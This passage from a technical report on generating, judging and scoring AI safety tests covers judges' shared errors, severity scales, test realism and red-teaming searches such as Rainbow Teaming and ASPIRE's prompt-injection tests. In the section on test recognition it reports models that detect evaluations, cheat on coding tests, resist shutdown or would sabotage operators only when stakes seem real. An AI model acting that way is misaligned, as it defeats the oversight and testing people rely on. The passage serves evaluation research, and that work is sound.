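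Chance accounts for some of the recorded failures. A system that answers a question correctly in 90% of runs has a 73% chance of passing all three initial runs, but it will still fail one later run in ten on average with the question unchanged. EMBERS runs each mutated input only once, so it cannot distinguish these chance failures from failures that the mutation caused. It also counts every wrong answer equally, regardless of how much harm the answer could do.

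Still, failures were spread across many questions. In one of the 16 combinations, the system answered all 90 original questions correctly three times in a row, but for 89 of them it got at least one mutated version wrong.

### One request in 26 wordings

Even a plain paraphrase can greatly change the probability of failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 309 queries from a public benchmark of harmful requests and had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewrites of each, with no attempt to get around safeguards. They then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each wording, using importance sampling to estimate probabilities too small to measure by just repeating the query.

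For one query to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of failure per run was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the most failure-prone rewrite, about 200,000 times as high. A thousand runs of the original would have a 99.9% chance of showing no failure, while ten runs of the rewrite would have an 88% chance of showing at least one. For the same query, the estimate rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B did worst on the same rewrite, but Llama-3.1-8B did worst on a different one, so a list of risky wordings for one model may miss those that matter for another.

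These figures compare each original query with the worst of its 25 rewrites, and a typical rewrite changes the probability less. Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates also tends to exaggerate the change. Angell and colleagues therefore checked 100 of the queries directly, drawing 100 answers to each original and 100 to its rewrite with the highest estimate. The share of queries with at least one harmful answer rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. This check shows that the effect is real, although the smallest estimates are imprecise.

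A clean result on one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure put the failure probability of that wording below about 0.1%, but they set no limit for any other. The worst wording can also account for most of the overall failure rate. If users chose equally among the 26 wordings of the Phi-4 query and only the worst one ever caused failures, the query would still fail 0.7% of the time, nearly 8,000 times as often as one would estimate from the original wording. With a fixed number of runs, a tester will often learn more by spreading them over several wordings than by repeating one. Bloom spreads its runs in this way when it varies a scenario.

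### When a rewrite asks for something else

All of this assumes that the rewrite keeps the seed's meaning, but even a single step can change it. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a paraphrase that changed a question about using meditation to "control" one's emotions into one about how to "manipulate" them. In the same paper, a change of style turned "a lot of restrictions" on Instagram into "extremely harsh restrictions". If each rewrite independently has a 90% chance of keeping the meaning, there is a 66% chance that it survives four rewrites and a 35% chance that it survives ten.

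Drift can also make a request impossible or unrealistic. The calendar request becomes impossible if the added constraints leave no free slot on Friday. A good assistant would then explain the problem and leave the meeting where it is, but a judge that expects a moved meeting would record a failure. After enough rewrites, the request might involve twelve guests in nine time zones and a ban on odd-numbered dates, which an assistant could still handle but hardly anyone would ask for.

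Li and colleagues examined the faulty inputs in an early check of their sample. In 63.2% of them, the mutation had removed a clue needed to identify the answer. One replaced the year and the scores in a question about the Eurovision Song Contest with vague descriptions. In 31.6%, the mutation changed the correct answer by asking for something extra, such as the sum of the digits of a politician's age at death. The remaining 5.1% did not follow the assigned mutation. The mutation behind the Eurovision question, which makes conditions less explicit, had the highest failure rate of the nine, at 66%. Some of its apparent success may therefore come from questions that no longer had a clear answer.

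Drift is a particular problem because it is more common among the apparent failures. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) examined 312 cases in which a model refused a harmful request but, according to automatic judges, complied with a rewritten version. Human annotators found that only 88 of these rewrites (28.2%) kept the harmful intent. In a sample of 150 from all the rewrites, 134 (89.3%) kept it. The annotators confirmed real compliance in 19 cases, all among the 88.

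The rarer the real failure, the larger the share of apparent failures caused by drift. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rewrites have drifted, and half of those look like failures because the system correctly answers a different, harmless request. If the system fails on 2% of the 900 faithful rewrites, there are 50 false failures and 18 real ones, so 74% of the apparent failures are false. If it fails on 0.1% of the faithful rewrites, 98% of the apparent failures are false.

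### Detecting drift and paying for it

For paraphrases, a program can check whether the seed and the rewrite imply each other. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses a separate language model to test both directions, because a rewrite that drops a condition still follows from the seed but no longer implies it. It also rejects any rewrite that is much less predictable to a language model than its seed, which removes garbled or unnatural wording.

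The two-way test does not suit operators that add something on purpose. "Move the meeting to Friday, but keep lunch free" implies "move the meeting to Friday", but the reverse is false, so the test would reject every added constraint. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026), which tests agents that store information between conversations, handles this by separating mutations that should preserve the correct answer from those meant to change the request. It makes one change at a time and accepts a mutation only if it can check the required conditions without looking at the agent's response, a requirement that Evol-Instruct's "sorry" rule would fail.

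Programming tasks allow firmer checks because a tester can run the code. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) rewrites the tests in coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass, to see whether a model cheats. To check a rewrite, it runs the original correct solution and an empty one, and drops the task if either passes. This removed 8.8% of one kind of rewrite and 3.4% of another on a set of real software projects. It could not run this check on a second benchmark, which had no standard solutions.

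Every filter also removes some useful tests. *BenchEvolver* kept 64 of the 90 rewritten problems that had passed its automatic checks, after human review and limits on difficulty. One limit excluded problems that models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, because they might be faulty. This is sensible for a benchmark that ranks models, but in a search for severe failures, an input that almost every model fails may be either faulty or the most valuable one in the suite, so it is worth checking before deletion. A filter for unnatural wording carries a similar risk, because real users make typing errors and write confusing sentences, and some failures may occur only on such inputs.

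Human review avoids some of these losses but takes time, so testers are tempted to review only the apparent failures. That catches false alarms but misses cases where the system passed because the rewrite had become easier or had lost the condition that made the original dangerous. In the sample of 150 rewrites, 16 were not confirmed as keeping the original intent. A suite that counted such inputs as passed tests would appear to cover requests that it didn't include.

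## Deciding whether a result is a failure and how severe it is

The simplest kind of judge is a fixed rule. For the billing assistant, a program could check whether a reply contains another customer's account number. The rule takes little compute and always produces the same result for the same reply, but it would miss a reply that reveals only the other customer's address.

Many failures have no such simple sign. Telling whether an assistant misled a customer requires reading the conversation, and developers usually give this job to a language model with written criteria. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the judge in the current version of Petri scores 38 dimensions from 1 to 10 and cites the messages behind each score, so a person can check its reasoning. Scoring every dimension at once can make a judge less accurate. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation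 Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, labelled 65 transcripts by hand for one dimension. A judge that scored only that dimension matched their labels better than one that scored every dimension in a single call.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. Labelling by a language model is about 15 times faster than human review and costs less than a tenth as much. Pinterest still has people label some items three times each, and it adopts a model's measurements only if they are close enough to the majority verdict.

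### From scores to a failure rate

A threshold, such as Bloom's 7 out of 10, turns graded scores into a failure rate. Bloom's users can also report the average score, but an average can hide the worst case, as three imaginary suites of 100 conversations show.

| Suite | Scores | Average | Share scoring 7 or more | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 conversations score 1, one scores 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 10 |
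| B | All 100 score 3 | 3.00 | 0% | 3 |
| C | 99 conversations score 1, one scores 7 | 1.06 | 1% | 7 |

Suite B has by far the worst average, although nothing serious happened in it. Using the threshold singles out A and C but ranks them equally. A developer who cares about rare severe failures needs the number of results at each severity level, and should also read the highest-scoring transcripts.

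Developers should also set the threshold before they see the results. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a paper on a model that screens responses for harmful content, found that choosing the best threshold separately for each benchmark inflated the average score by about three points. Developers can't choose thresholds this way for a filter in real use, because they don't know in advance which benchmark each request will resemble.

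Scores near the threshold can also change when the same judge scores a transcript again. Gupta and colleagues had judges score each transcript five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, but GPT-5's scores varied widely, especially for transcripts with a high average score. Consistent scores can still be wrong, so developers also need to compare them with human scores, as Bloom's developers did.

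### What severity scales measure

Bloom's score measures how clearly a behaviour appears, not how much harm it does. In a test for flattery, a model that lavishly praises a user's poem for ten turns could score 10, while a model that praises a diabetic user's plan to stop taking insulin just once might score lower, even though the user could die as a result.

*XGUARD* (Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues, 2025) grades responses to 3,840 prompts about extremism on a scale from 0 to 4. The levels are refusal (0), ambiguous content (1), sympathy for extremist views (2), active propaganda (3), and help with recruiting or planning attacks (4). On a simple count of successes and failures, Gemma 2 produced extremist content for 97% of the prompts, but many of its responses were at levels 2 and 3. *XGUARD* places the limit of lawful expression between those two levels, so the 97% mixes objectionable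 opinions with propaganda. The scale grades the kind of text rather than its effects, so a useless attack plan ranks above propaganda that persuades thousands of people.

If the system is an agent, a judge can look at what it did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades an agent's worst completed action by whether anyone can undo it, whether it affects people other than the user, and whether it gives someone new access. Levels 0 and 1 are for runs in which no harm occurred. Level 2 is a reversible action that affects only the user, and level 3 is an irreversible one. Level 4 is an action that affects someone else, and level 5 is one that grants access. Level 6 is a chain of increasingly severe harmful actions.

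Owiredu-Ashley applied the scale to an existing benchmark in which outsiders try to misuse an agent. One defence cut the success rate of these attempts from 40% to zero by the benchmark's rule, but one run still reached level 4 through a kind of action that the rule did not check. Another defence lowered the success rate from 48% to 40%, while the number of runs at level 5 or 6 rose from one in 50 to three in 50. This is weak evidence that the defence caused more such runs, because if it had no effect on them, at least three of the four would occur with the defence in place 31% of the time by chance.

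This scale comes closer to measuring harm, but it grades the type of effect, not how much harm it does. Deleting a shopping list and deleting the only copy of a thesis are both level 3, while giving a stranger access to a lunch menu is level 5. Two other scales define their levels by consequences. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates potential harm to a user, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, rates harm to society.

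| Scale | Range | Top level | What it grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom (Gupta and colleagues) | 1–10 | The behaviour is unmistakable | How strongly a chosen behaviour appears |
| XGUARD (Abishethvarman and colleagues) | 0–4 | Help with recruiting or attacks | The kind of text |
| Owiredu-Ashley | 0–6 | A chain of increasingly harmful actions | The type of effect |
| *Safe for Whom?* | 1–7 | Death, permanent disability or complete financial ruin | Potential harm to one user |
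| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 1–5 | Over a million deaths, or losses of at least $100 billion | Harm to society |

One user's death is at the top of one severity scale and far below the top of another, so readers can't interpret a count of "catastrophic" failures without knowing the scale. To calculate expected harm, developers also have to assign a loss to each level, because a ranking alone can't establish whether ten failures at level 4 are worse than one at level 5. Most tests take place in simulation, so a judge using a scale of consequences has to predict the harm a failure would cause in real use.

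### Why most flags are false when failures are rare

Suppose a system fails severely once in 100,000 conversations. A judge catches 95% of these failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good conversations, which sounds excellent. In a million conversations there are about 10 real failures, of which it catches 9 or 10. But it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 good conversations. In general, the share of flags that are real is

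cp / (cp + a(1 − p)),

where p is the true failure rate, c the share of failures that the judge catches, and a the share of good results that it wrongly flags. Here the answer is 0.9%. The judge's raw failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the true rate.

Catching every failure would raise the share of flags that are real failures to only 1.0%, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to 8.7%. Dobi and colleagues point out that even when one item in 1,000 breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. Pinterest therefore adjusts its instructions to the model mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping the share of violations caught above a minimum. Its reviewers find that most false alarms are borderline cases and few are completely harmless. In a test suite, such borderline cases might be near misses worth reading.

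A developer who knows both of the judge's error rates can correct the raw rate:

true rate = (flag rate − a) / (c − a).

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimate c and a from human-labelled examples and calculate a confidence interval that allows for errors in those estimates. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled answers are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within a range of ten percentage points, even with a judge that wrongly passes 30% of bad answers.

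When failures are rare, the correction is far more sensitive to small errors in the estimated false-alarm rate. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.1% but the developer believes it is 0.09%, the corrected failure rate in the example above is more than 11 times too high. If the developer believes it is 0.11%, the corrected rate is negative. People would have to label about 10 million good conversations to measure the false-alarm rate with a standard error as small as the true failure rate. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits they were given, has a milder version of this problem because its judge flags too much. Its main results are the violations that a program can verify and the total including the judge's raw flags, and it uses the corrected figure as a secondary check.

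Missed failures cause the opposite error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimated that a judge of agents that carry out transactions for customers caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. In one part of the study the judge flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a true rate from a flag rate of zero. If a judge is known to catch a fifth of failures, then by the rule of three, a thousand runs without a flag allow a true failure rate of up to 1.5%, compared with 0.3% if the judge caught every failure. If the share it catches is unknown, those runs put no upper limit on the true rate.

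### What a second judge adds

If a second judge with the same error rates as the first reads only the flagged conversations, the result depends heavily on whether the two judges make the same mistakes.

| Review of the million conversations | Real failures still flagged | False alarms still flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Second judge with independent errors | 9 | 1 | 90% |
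| Second judge repeats 10% of the false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Second judge repeats 50% of the false alarms | 9 | 500 | 2% |

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models to decide whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, using 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would have been expected. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

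Kohli measured the loss by applying the correction formula for near-duplicate tests to judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. People often disagree about these sentence pairs, and the models were wrong on about a third of them, so the exact figures may not apply to obvious failures.

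Studies of other tasks found similar results, though. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the style of the instructions did not remove the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that when a specialised grading model was confident but wrong, the median score of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 73 of 84 cases. *SynthAVE* (2026) checks product descriptions in online shops, and its 21 combinations of model and instructions were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Its panel still did better than any single judge, and errors were less correlated between model families (0.34) than within them (0.53). Choosing judges from different developers therefore helps, but much less than the independent case in the table suggests.

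The errors that graders share can be worst on the most severe failures. Owiredu-Ashley had three leading models from different companies grade 188 runs, and compared their grades with those of a program that applied the scale mechanically. The models agreed closely with each other (reliability of 0.91 out of 1), but all three gave level 4 to every run that the program put at level 6, because they noticed the worst single action and missed the escalation. There were only a few such runs, but high overall agreement between the models would have hidden the problem however many there were.

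Human reviewers may notice failures that all the models miss. Reading the 1,010 flagged conversations at five minutes each would take about 84 hours, which is reasonable for a serious risk. Reading all one million would take more than 83,000 hours, and a random sample of the unflagged ones is unlikely to include a missed failure, since only about one in two million contains one. A developer can instead mix known failures into the transcripts and count how many the judge catches, although known failures may be easier to spot than new ones.

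### When the test input is invalid

A judge can also be wrong because the test input makes no sense or no longer has the expected answer, as happens when rewriting a seed changes its meaning. Before language models were commonly used to write tests, researchers studied this problem in image classifiers. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) tested five generators designed to produce images that a classifier misreads. When a generator alters an image of a 5, a different answer from the classifier is a failure only if the altered image still shows a 5.

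Automated checks accepted 84% of the generated images as valid, meaning they still belonged to the right domain, such as handwritten digits. The checks agreed with human assessors in 78% of cases. But valid images often no longer showed the original object. For house numbers, on average only 38% of valid images kept their original digit, so most of the apparent failures were false. People judged 90% of one generator's images to be house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed the right digit.

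The automated checks also rejected good tests. They compared each image with the classifier's training data and rejected at least 99% of the house-number images from another generator, although people accepted 61% of those images.

Newer generators still produce many invalid tests. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) varied a setting that pulls generated images towards an average one. Among handwritten digits that the classifier had misread, people judged 44% valid without the setting and 80% with it at a moderate level. For small colour photographs, the share rose from 52% to 68%. The valid images became less varied, by about 22% for digits and 10% for photographs. When the program chose the level separately for each digit, people judged 60% valid, and those images were more varied than without the setting. Each share judged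 valid comes from only 25 images, so small differences could be due to chance.

A second judge does not solve this problem if both judges compare the system's answer with the same outdated expected answer, so someone has to check the input itself.

### When the model recognises the test

A test with a valid input and an accurate judge can still give a misleading result if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Researchers call this detection "evaluation awareness". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often stated that it was being tested.

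Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) introduced two remedies. A realism classifier checks each action the auditor plans and returns implausible ones for rewriting before the tested model sees them. The developers also rewrote the seed instructions by hand, adding concrete background and making opportunities for misconduct less obvious. With both remedies, the rate at which Claude models showed that they recognised the test fell by a median of 47.3%. It fell by 37.2% with the classifier alone and by 21.7% with the new seeds alone. These are relative reductions, so with both remedies a rate of 20% would fall to about 10.5%.

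This measure does not count cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Making a test more realistic also sometimes stops it from working. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative in the new version, but Anthropic found that some had overlooked the subtler opportunities to do so. A lower failure rate in such cases does not mean that the model would behave better if it noticed the opportunity.

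The realism win rate measures how often a judge mistakes a test transcript for a real one. The judge sees one of each and has to pick the real one, so a win rate of 50% would mean that it cannot tell them apart. This measure does not depend on what the tested model mentions. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests of whether a model cheats on programming tasks. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (November 2026) goes further by continuing its tests from real sessions.

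Real materials helped much less when the stakes were higher. In a scenario where the model learned that it would be shut down and could prevent this, the win rate stayed near zero when real materials were added to the original seed. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the new seed raised it to 19.3%. The situation itself reveals that it is a test, since few real users put a model in that position.

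This matters most for severe failures that a model might show only when it believes the stakes are real. A model that makes arithmetic mistakes will probably make them in tests too. But suppose a model sabotages its operators only when it thinks the effects would be real, and it recognises 95% of tests. Only about 50 of a thousand tests could then reveal the sabotage. If none did, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 6%, not 0.3%, on the failure rate in situations the model doesn't recognise as tests. If the model recognised every test, the results would put no bound on that rate, however many tests it passed.

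Kissane and colleagues found that a judge was more likely to mistake real conversations for tests if they involved harmful requests. A model might therefore mistake some real emergencies for tests and behave as it does in tests, which would make its test results more representative of those cases.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) built a model that produces a particular marker when it treats a situation as a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. This shows that a model's behaviour can depend on recognising a test, but the researchers had built that dependence in. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed the internal signs of recognition in two models, and neither showed more self-preservation.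 In one of them, self-preservation fell whether the researchers suppressed recognition or encouraged it, so the intervention may have disturbed the model in other ways.

Ahlqvist and colleagues found that realism can change which failures appear. Their auditor drafted several versions of each test step, and a copy of the tested model criticised them and chose the most realistic. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. In the more realistic tests, Sonnet 4.6 complied more often with harmful requests hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5 showed less misconduct, mainly because the tests no longer contained the blatant wrongdoing that had led it to take drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. Using only realistic tests could therefore miss failures that occur only in extreme situations.

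In Kissane and colleagues' tests, the more realistic versions did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. They caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is at least 99% sure whether a situation is real, and a test that a judge can still recognise as a test two times in three is unlikely to produce that level of certainty.

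## How diversity and coverage are scored and used to steer generation

Diversity metrics and coverage scores describe a suite of test inputs, not the system's responses to them. Developers use these scores to compare suites and decide what the generator should write next. A setting that fixes the number of distinct scenarios, such as Bloom's, does not measure how distinct they are.

### Overlap in wording

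Self-BLEU measures how many words and phrases the texts in a suite share. It builds on BLEU, an older score from machine translation that compares a text with one or more reference texts. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, proposed comparing each generated text with all the others and taking the average:

Self-BLEU = (1/n) Σ BLEU(xᵢ, all the other texts).

A high Self-BLEU score means low diversity, so some researchers report 1 − Self-BLEU. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this with the simplest version of BLEU, the share of a text's words that also appear in the references. For example, a suite might contain three requests to the billing assistant: "Please cancel my late fee", "Please refund my late fee" and "Why was I charged twice". Four of the five words in each of the first two requests appear elsewhere in the suite, and none of the words in the third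 do. Self-BLEU is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 0.53, so the diversity score is 0.47.

Other versions also count matching runs of words, which can change the score a great deal. For one text generator that Zhu and colleagues tested, Self-BLEU was 0.92 with runs of up to two words and 0.41 with runs of up to five. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found no standard implementation and large differences between the versions used in different papers. The original code includes each text among its own references, which raises the score. Self-BLEU also tends to rise as a suite grows, because each added text is another possible match, so comparisons are fair only between suites of the same size.

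The score does not reflect meaning. "Delete all files except the backup" and "Delete all files including the backup" share five of their six words, but only the second could destroy the last copy of someone's work. "Please cancel my late fee" and "Kindly waive this overdue charge" share no words but ask for the same thing. A generator can therefore improve its score just by using synonyms.

### Distance between meanings

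An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The mean pairwise distance of a suite is the average of

1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)

over all pairs of texts. Suppose suite A has four texts, and every pair has a similarity of 0.4. Its mean distance is 0.6. Suite B has two texts with a similarity of 0, and contains each of them twice. Four of its six pairs have a distance of 1 and two have a distance of 0, so its mean distance is 0.67. Two ideas repeated have beaten four different ones.

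Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, avoid this by calculating an effective number of different texts. They put the similarities between all n texts in an n × n table, divide every entry by n and find the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These add up to 1 and show how the suite's content divides among independent directions. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The Vendi score ranges from 1, when all n texts are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common. Suite A has one eigenvalue of 0.55 and three of 0.15, which give a score of 3.3. Suite B has eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which give a score of 2. The Vendi score therefore ranks Suite A higher, whereas average distance ranks Suite B higher. The Vendi score also keeps rising as groups of unrelated texts are added, while average distance levels off. Going from 50 equally common, unrelated groups to 100 doubles the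 Vendi score but raises the average distance (counting each text's distance from itself) only from 0.98 to 0.99.

However, a single unusual test barely raises the Vendi score. A suite with 99 copies of one text and one unrelated text scores 1.06. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces versions of the score that weight common and rare content differently. One version counts every non-zero eigenvalue equally, so this suite would score 2, but a trivial rewording would raise the score as much as an unrelated text does.

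*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 diversity measures on real text, using sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. Each series of sets varied only in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how much the topics differed. The researchers checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. Mean pairwise distance is the most widely used of the 21, but its average correlation with the right order was only about half as high as on simulated data, and the paper advises against using it. The best measure was graph entropy, which treats the texts as a network and had an average correlation of 0.88. The Vendi score reached 0.77.

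Measured diversity also depends on the embedding model and the length of the prompts. Su and colleagues found that a model trained to recognise writing style could not measure diversity of subject. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that prompts from an untrained generator had average distances of 0.24 to 0.26 among the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 among the longest third. A generator that starts to write longer prompts may therefore seem to lose variety. Similarity in meaning also does not show that two prompts are equally harmful, since requests to transfer 100 euros and 100,000 euros would probably have very similar embeddings.

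### Counting categories

If each test has a category, a developer can score the suite from the counts alone. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the shares of tests in each category. Two common scores are

entropy = −Σ q ln q

Gini-Simpson index = 1 − Σ q².

The Gini-Simpson index is the chance that two tests picked at random, with the same test allowed twice, belong to different categories. Entropy is harder to interpret, but dividing it by the logarithm of the number of categories puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A cruder score is the share of categories with at least one test. Developers often apply this score to a grid that combines two lists. For example, ten topics and ten types of user make 100 cells. The table shows all three scores for 100 tests in four categories.

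| Tests in each category | Gini-Simpson | Entropy ÷ ln 4 | Categories filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 100% |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 100% |

The share of categories filled is the same for the first and last suites, because a category counts as filled whether it has one test or 97. Gini-Simpson depends mostly on the largest categories. It ranks the suite that misses two categories just above the one with 70 tests in a single category, while entropy reverses that order.

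All three measures ignore how similar the categories are and how much the tests within a category vary. Twenty-five copies of one prompt count the same as 25 different prompts in the same category. A developer can also raise Gini-Simpson and entropy without writing new tests, by splitting "late fees" into "late fees under 10 euros" and "late fees of 10 euros or more".

### Activity inside the network

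Neuron coverage measures coverage of internal states. A neural network consists of many small units, often called neurons, each of which produces a number for every input. The tester chooses a threshold and calculates

neuron coverage = neurons that exceed the threshold on at least one test ÷ all neurons.

Suppose one test activates neurons 1 to 4 in a ten-neuron network and another activates neurons 3 to 6. Together they cover six neurons, or 60%. A third test that activates neurons 2 and 5 adds nothing to the score, even though no earlier test activated them together. This is a serious gap if a failure depends on a combination of neurons. A network with only 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, and a test suite can cover every neuron while missing most of the pairs. Lowering the threshold at which a neuron counts as activated also raises coverage without any change to the tests. Measuring coverage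 requires access to the network's internals, which developers who build on another company's model usually lack.

### When to spread tests out

None of these scores depends on where the failures are. Suppose that inputs fall into 100 cells, that a severe failure occurs on 1% of the inputs in one cell and nowhere else, and that a developer can run only 100 tests.

With one test in each of the 100 cells, every share is 0.01, so the Gini-Simpson index is 1 − 100 × 0.01² = 0.99. Only one test falls in the dangerous cell, and it has a 1% chance of triggering the failure. If the developer puts all 100 tests in the dangerous cell, the index falls to 1 − 1² = 0, but the chance of seeing the failure at least once rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

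Few developers know which cell is dangerous. A developer who picks one cell at random has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the dangerous one, so the overall chance of finding the failure falls to 0.01 × 63% = 0.63%. The table also includes two suites that put ten tests in each of ten cells.

| Where the 100 tests go | Gini-Simpson | Chance of finding the failure |
|---|---|---|
| One in each cell | 0.99 | 1% |
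| Ten in each of ten random cells | 0.90 | 0.96% |
| All in one random cell | 0 | 0.63% |
| Ten in each of ten cells, when the developer knows that one of the ten is dangerous | 0.90 | 9.6% |
| All in the dangerous cell | 0 | 63% |

When nothing is known about where failures lie, spreading tests out is the right choice. A randomly chosen suite triggers the failure 0.01 times on average, whether its tests are spread out or concentrated. But a concentrated suite usually misses the cell that contains the failure, and when it hits that cell it may trigger the same failure several times, and the repeats add little.

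The benefit of spreading tests across cells depends on what fraction of the inputs in the dangerous cell fail. If all of them failed, running one test per cell would be certain to find the failure, while putting every test in one random cell would have a 1% chance. If only one input in 10,000 failed, the two strategies would be almost equally likely to miss it.

Knowing where failures lie helps much more than spreading tests out. The two suites with an index of 0.90 differ tenfold in their chance of finding the failure. Putting every test in one cell beats an even spread once the developer has about a 1.6% chance of picking the right cell, compared with 1% for a blind guess, and a single incident report could easily raise the chance that much. The example has only one failure, though, and a developer who expects several in different cells has a reason to test more than one cell.

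### An archive with one place per cell

Most methods for steering a generator combine the two ideas, searching widely while using earlier results to decide where to look. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, adapted a search algorithm called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best input found so far in each cell of a grid. For a tester, "best" means the input with the worst result. *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later method of the same kind, sets out the original algorithm:

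1. Generate some random inputs, score them and store each one in its cell.
2. Pick a stored input at random and alter it.
3. Score the new input and work out its cell.
4. Store it there if the cell is empty or holds an input with a lower score.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Rainbow Teaming chooses the target cell first, favouring cells with weak results, and a language model then rewrites a stored prompt to suit that cell. A judge compares the tested model's answers to the new prompt and the cell's current prompt, and the archive keeps the prompt that drew the more unsafe answer. Comparing answers has an advantage over scoring them on a fixed scale, where no new prompt can replace one that already has the top score.

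Rewriting stored prompts helps because a prompt that exposes a weakness in one cell is often a good starting point for another. In a version that searched for trivia questions a model would get wrong, rewriting stored questions filled 97% of the archive's cells with a Self-BLEU of 0.50, compared with 90% and 0.60 when each question was written from scratch.

For safety tests, Samvelyan and colleagues combined ten kinds of risk with ten styles of request, giving 100 cells that each store one prompt. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored prompts drew unsafe answers from small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. This rate is high partly because each cell keeps only its winning prompt.

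A full archive can still contain many near-copies of the same prompt. Samvelyan and colleagues' method files each prompt under the cell it was meant for without checking that it fits, so variants of one widely effective prompt can fill many cells. To prevent this, they discard the roughly 24% of new prompts whose wording is too close to that of the prompt they came from. Removing this filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99% but made the prompts more alike, raising Self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.79. A count of filled cells would not have shown this loss of diversity.

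The archive can also collect the judge's mistakes, because a prompt that the judge wrongly scores higher replaces the one stored in its cell. In a cybersecurity version, automatic grading counted every stored prompt as a success against all four tested models, while human experts agreed on 80% to 94%. Each cell also holds only one prompt, so the archive keeps only one of two unrelated severe failures that belong in the same cell.

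A search can use an agent's structure in place of a grid. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents obey instructions that outsiders have hidden in content such as emails. Its program maps the routes by which such content could reach an agent's actions, and records which steps are untested, confirmed or blocked. One part proposes tests for unexplored routes, and another follows up promising ones. The tests reached 98.4% of the agents' tools and all of their environments, which measures coverage of the agents' parts rather than of their failure types. About half of the tests succeeded.

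### Rewards for novelty

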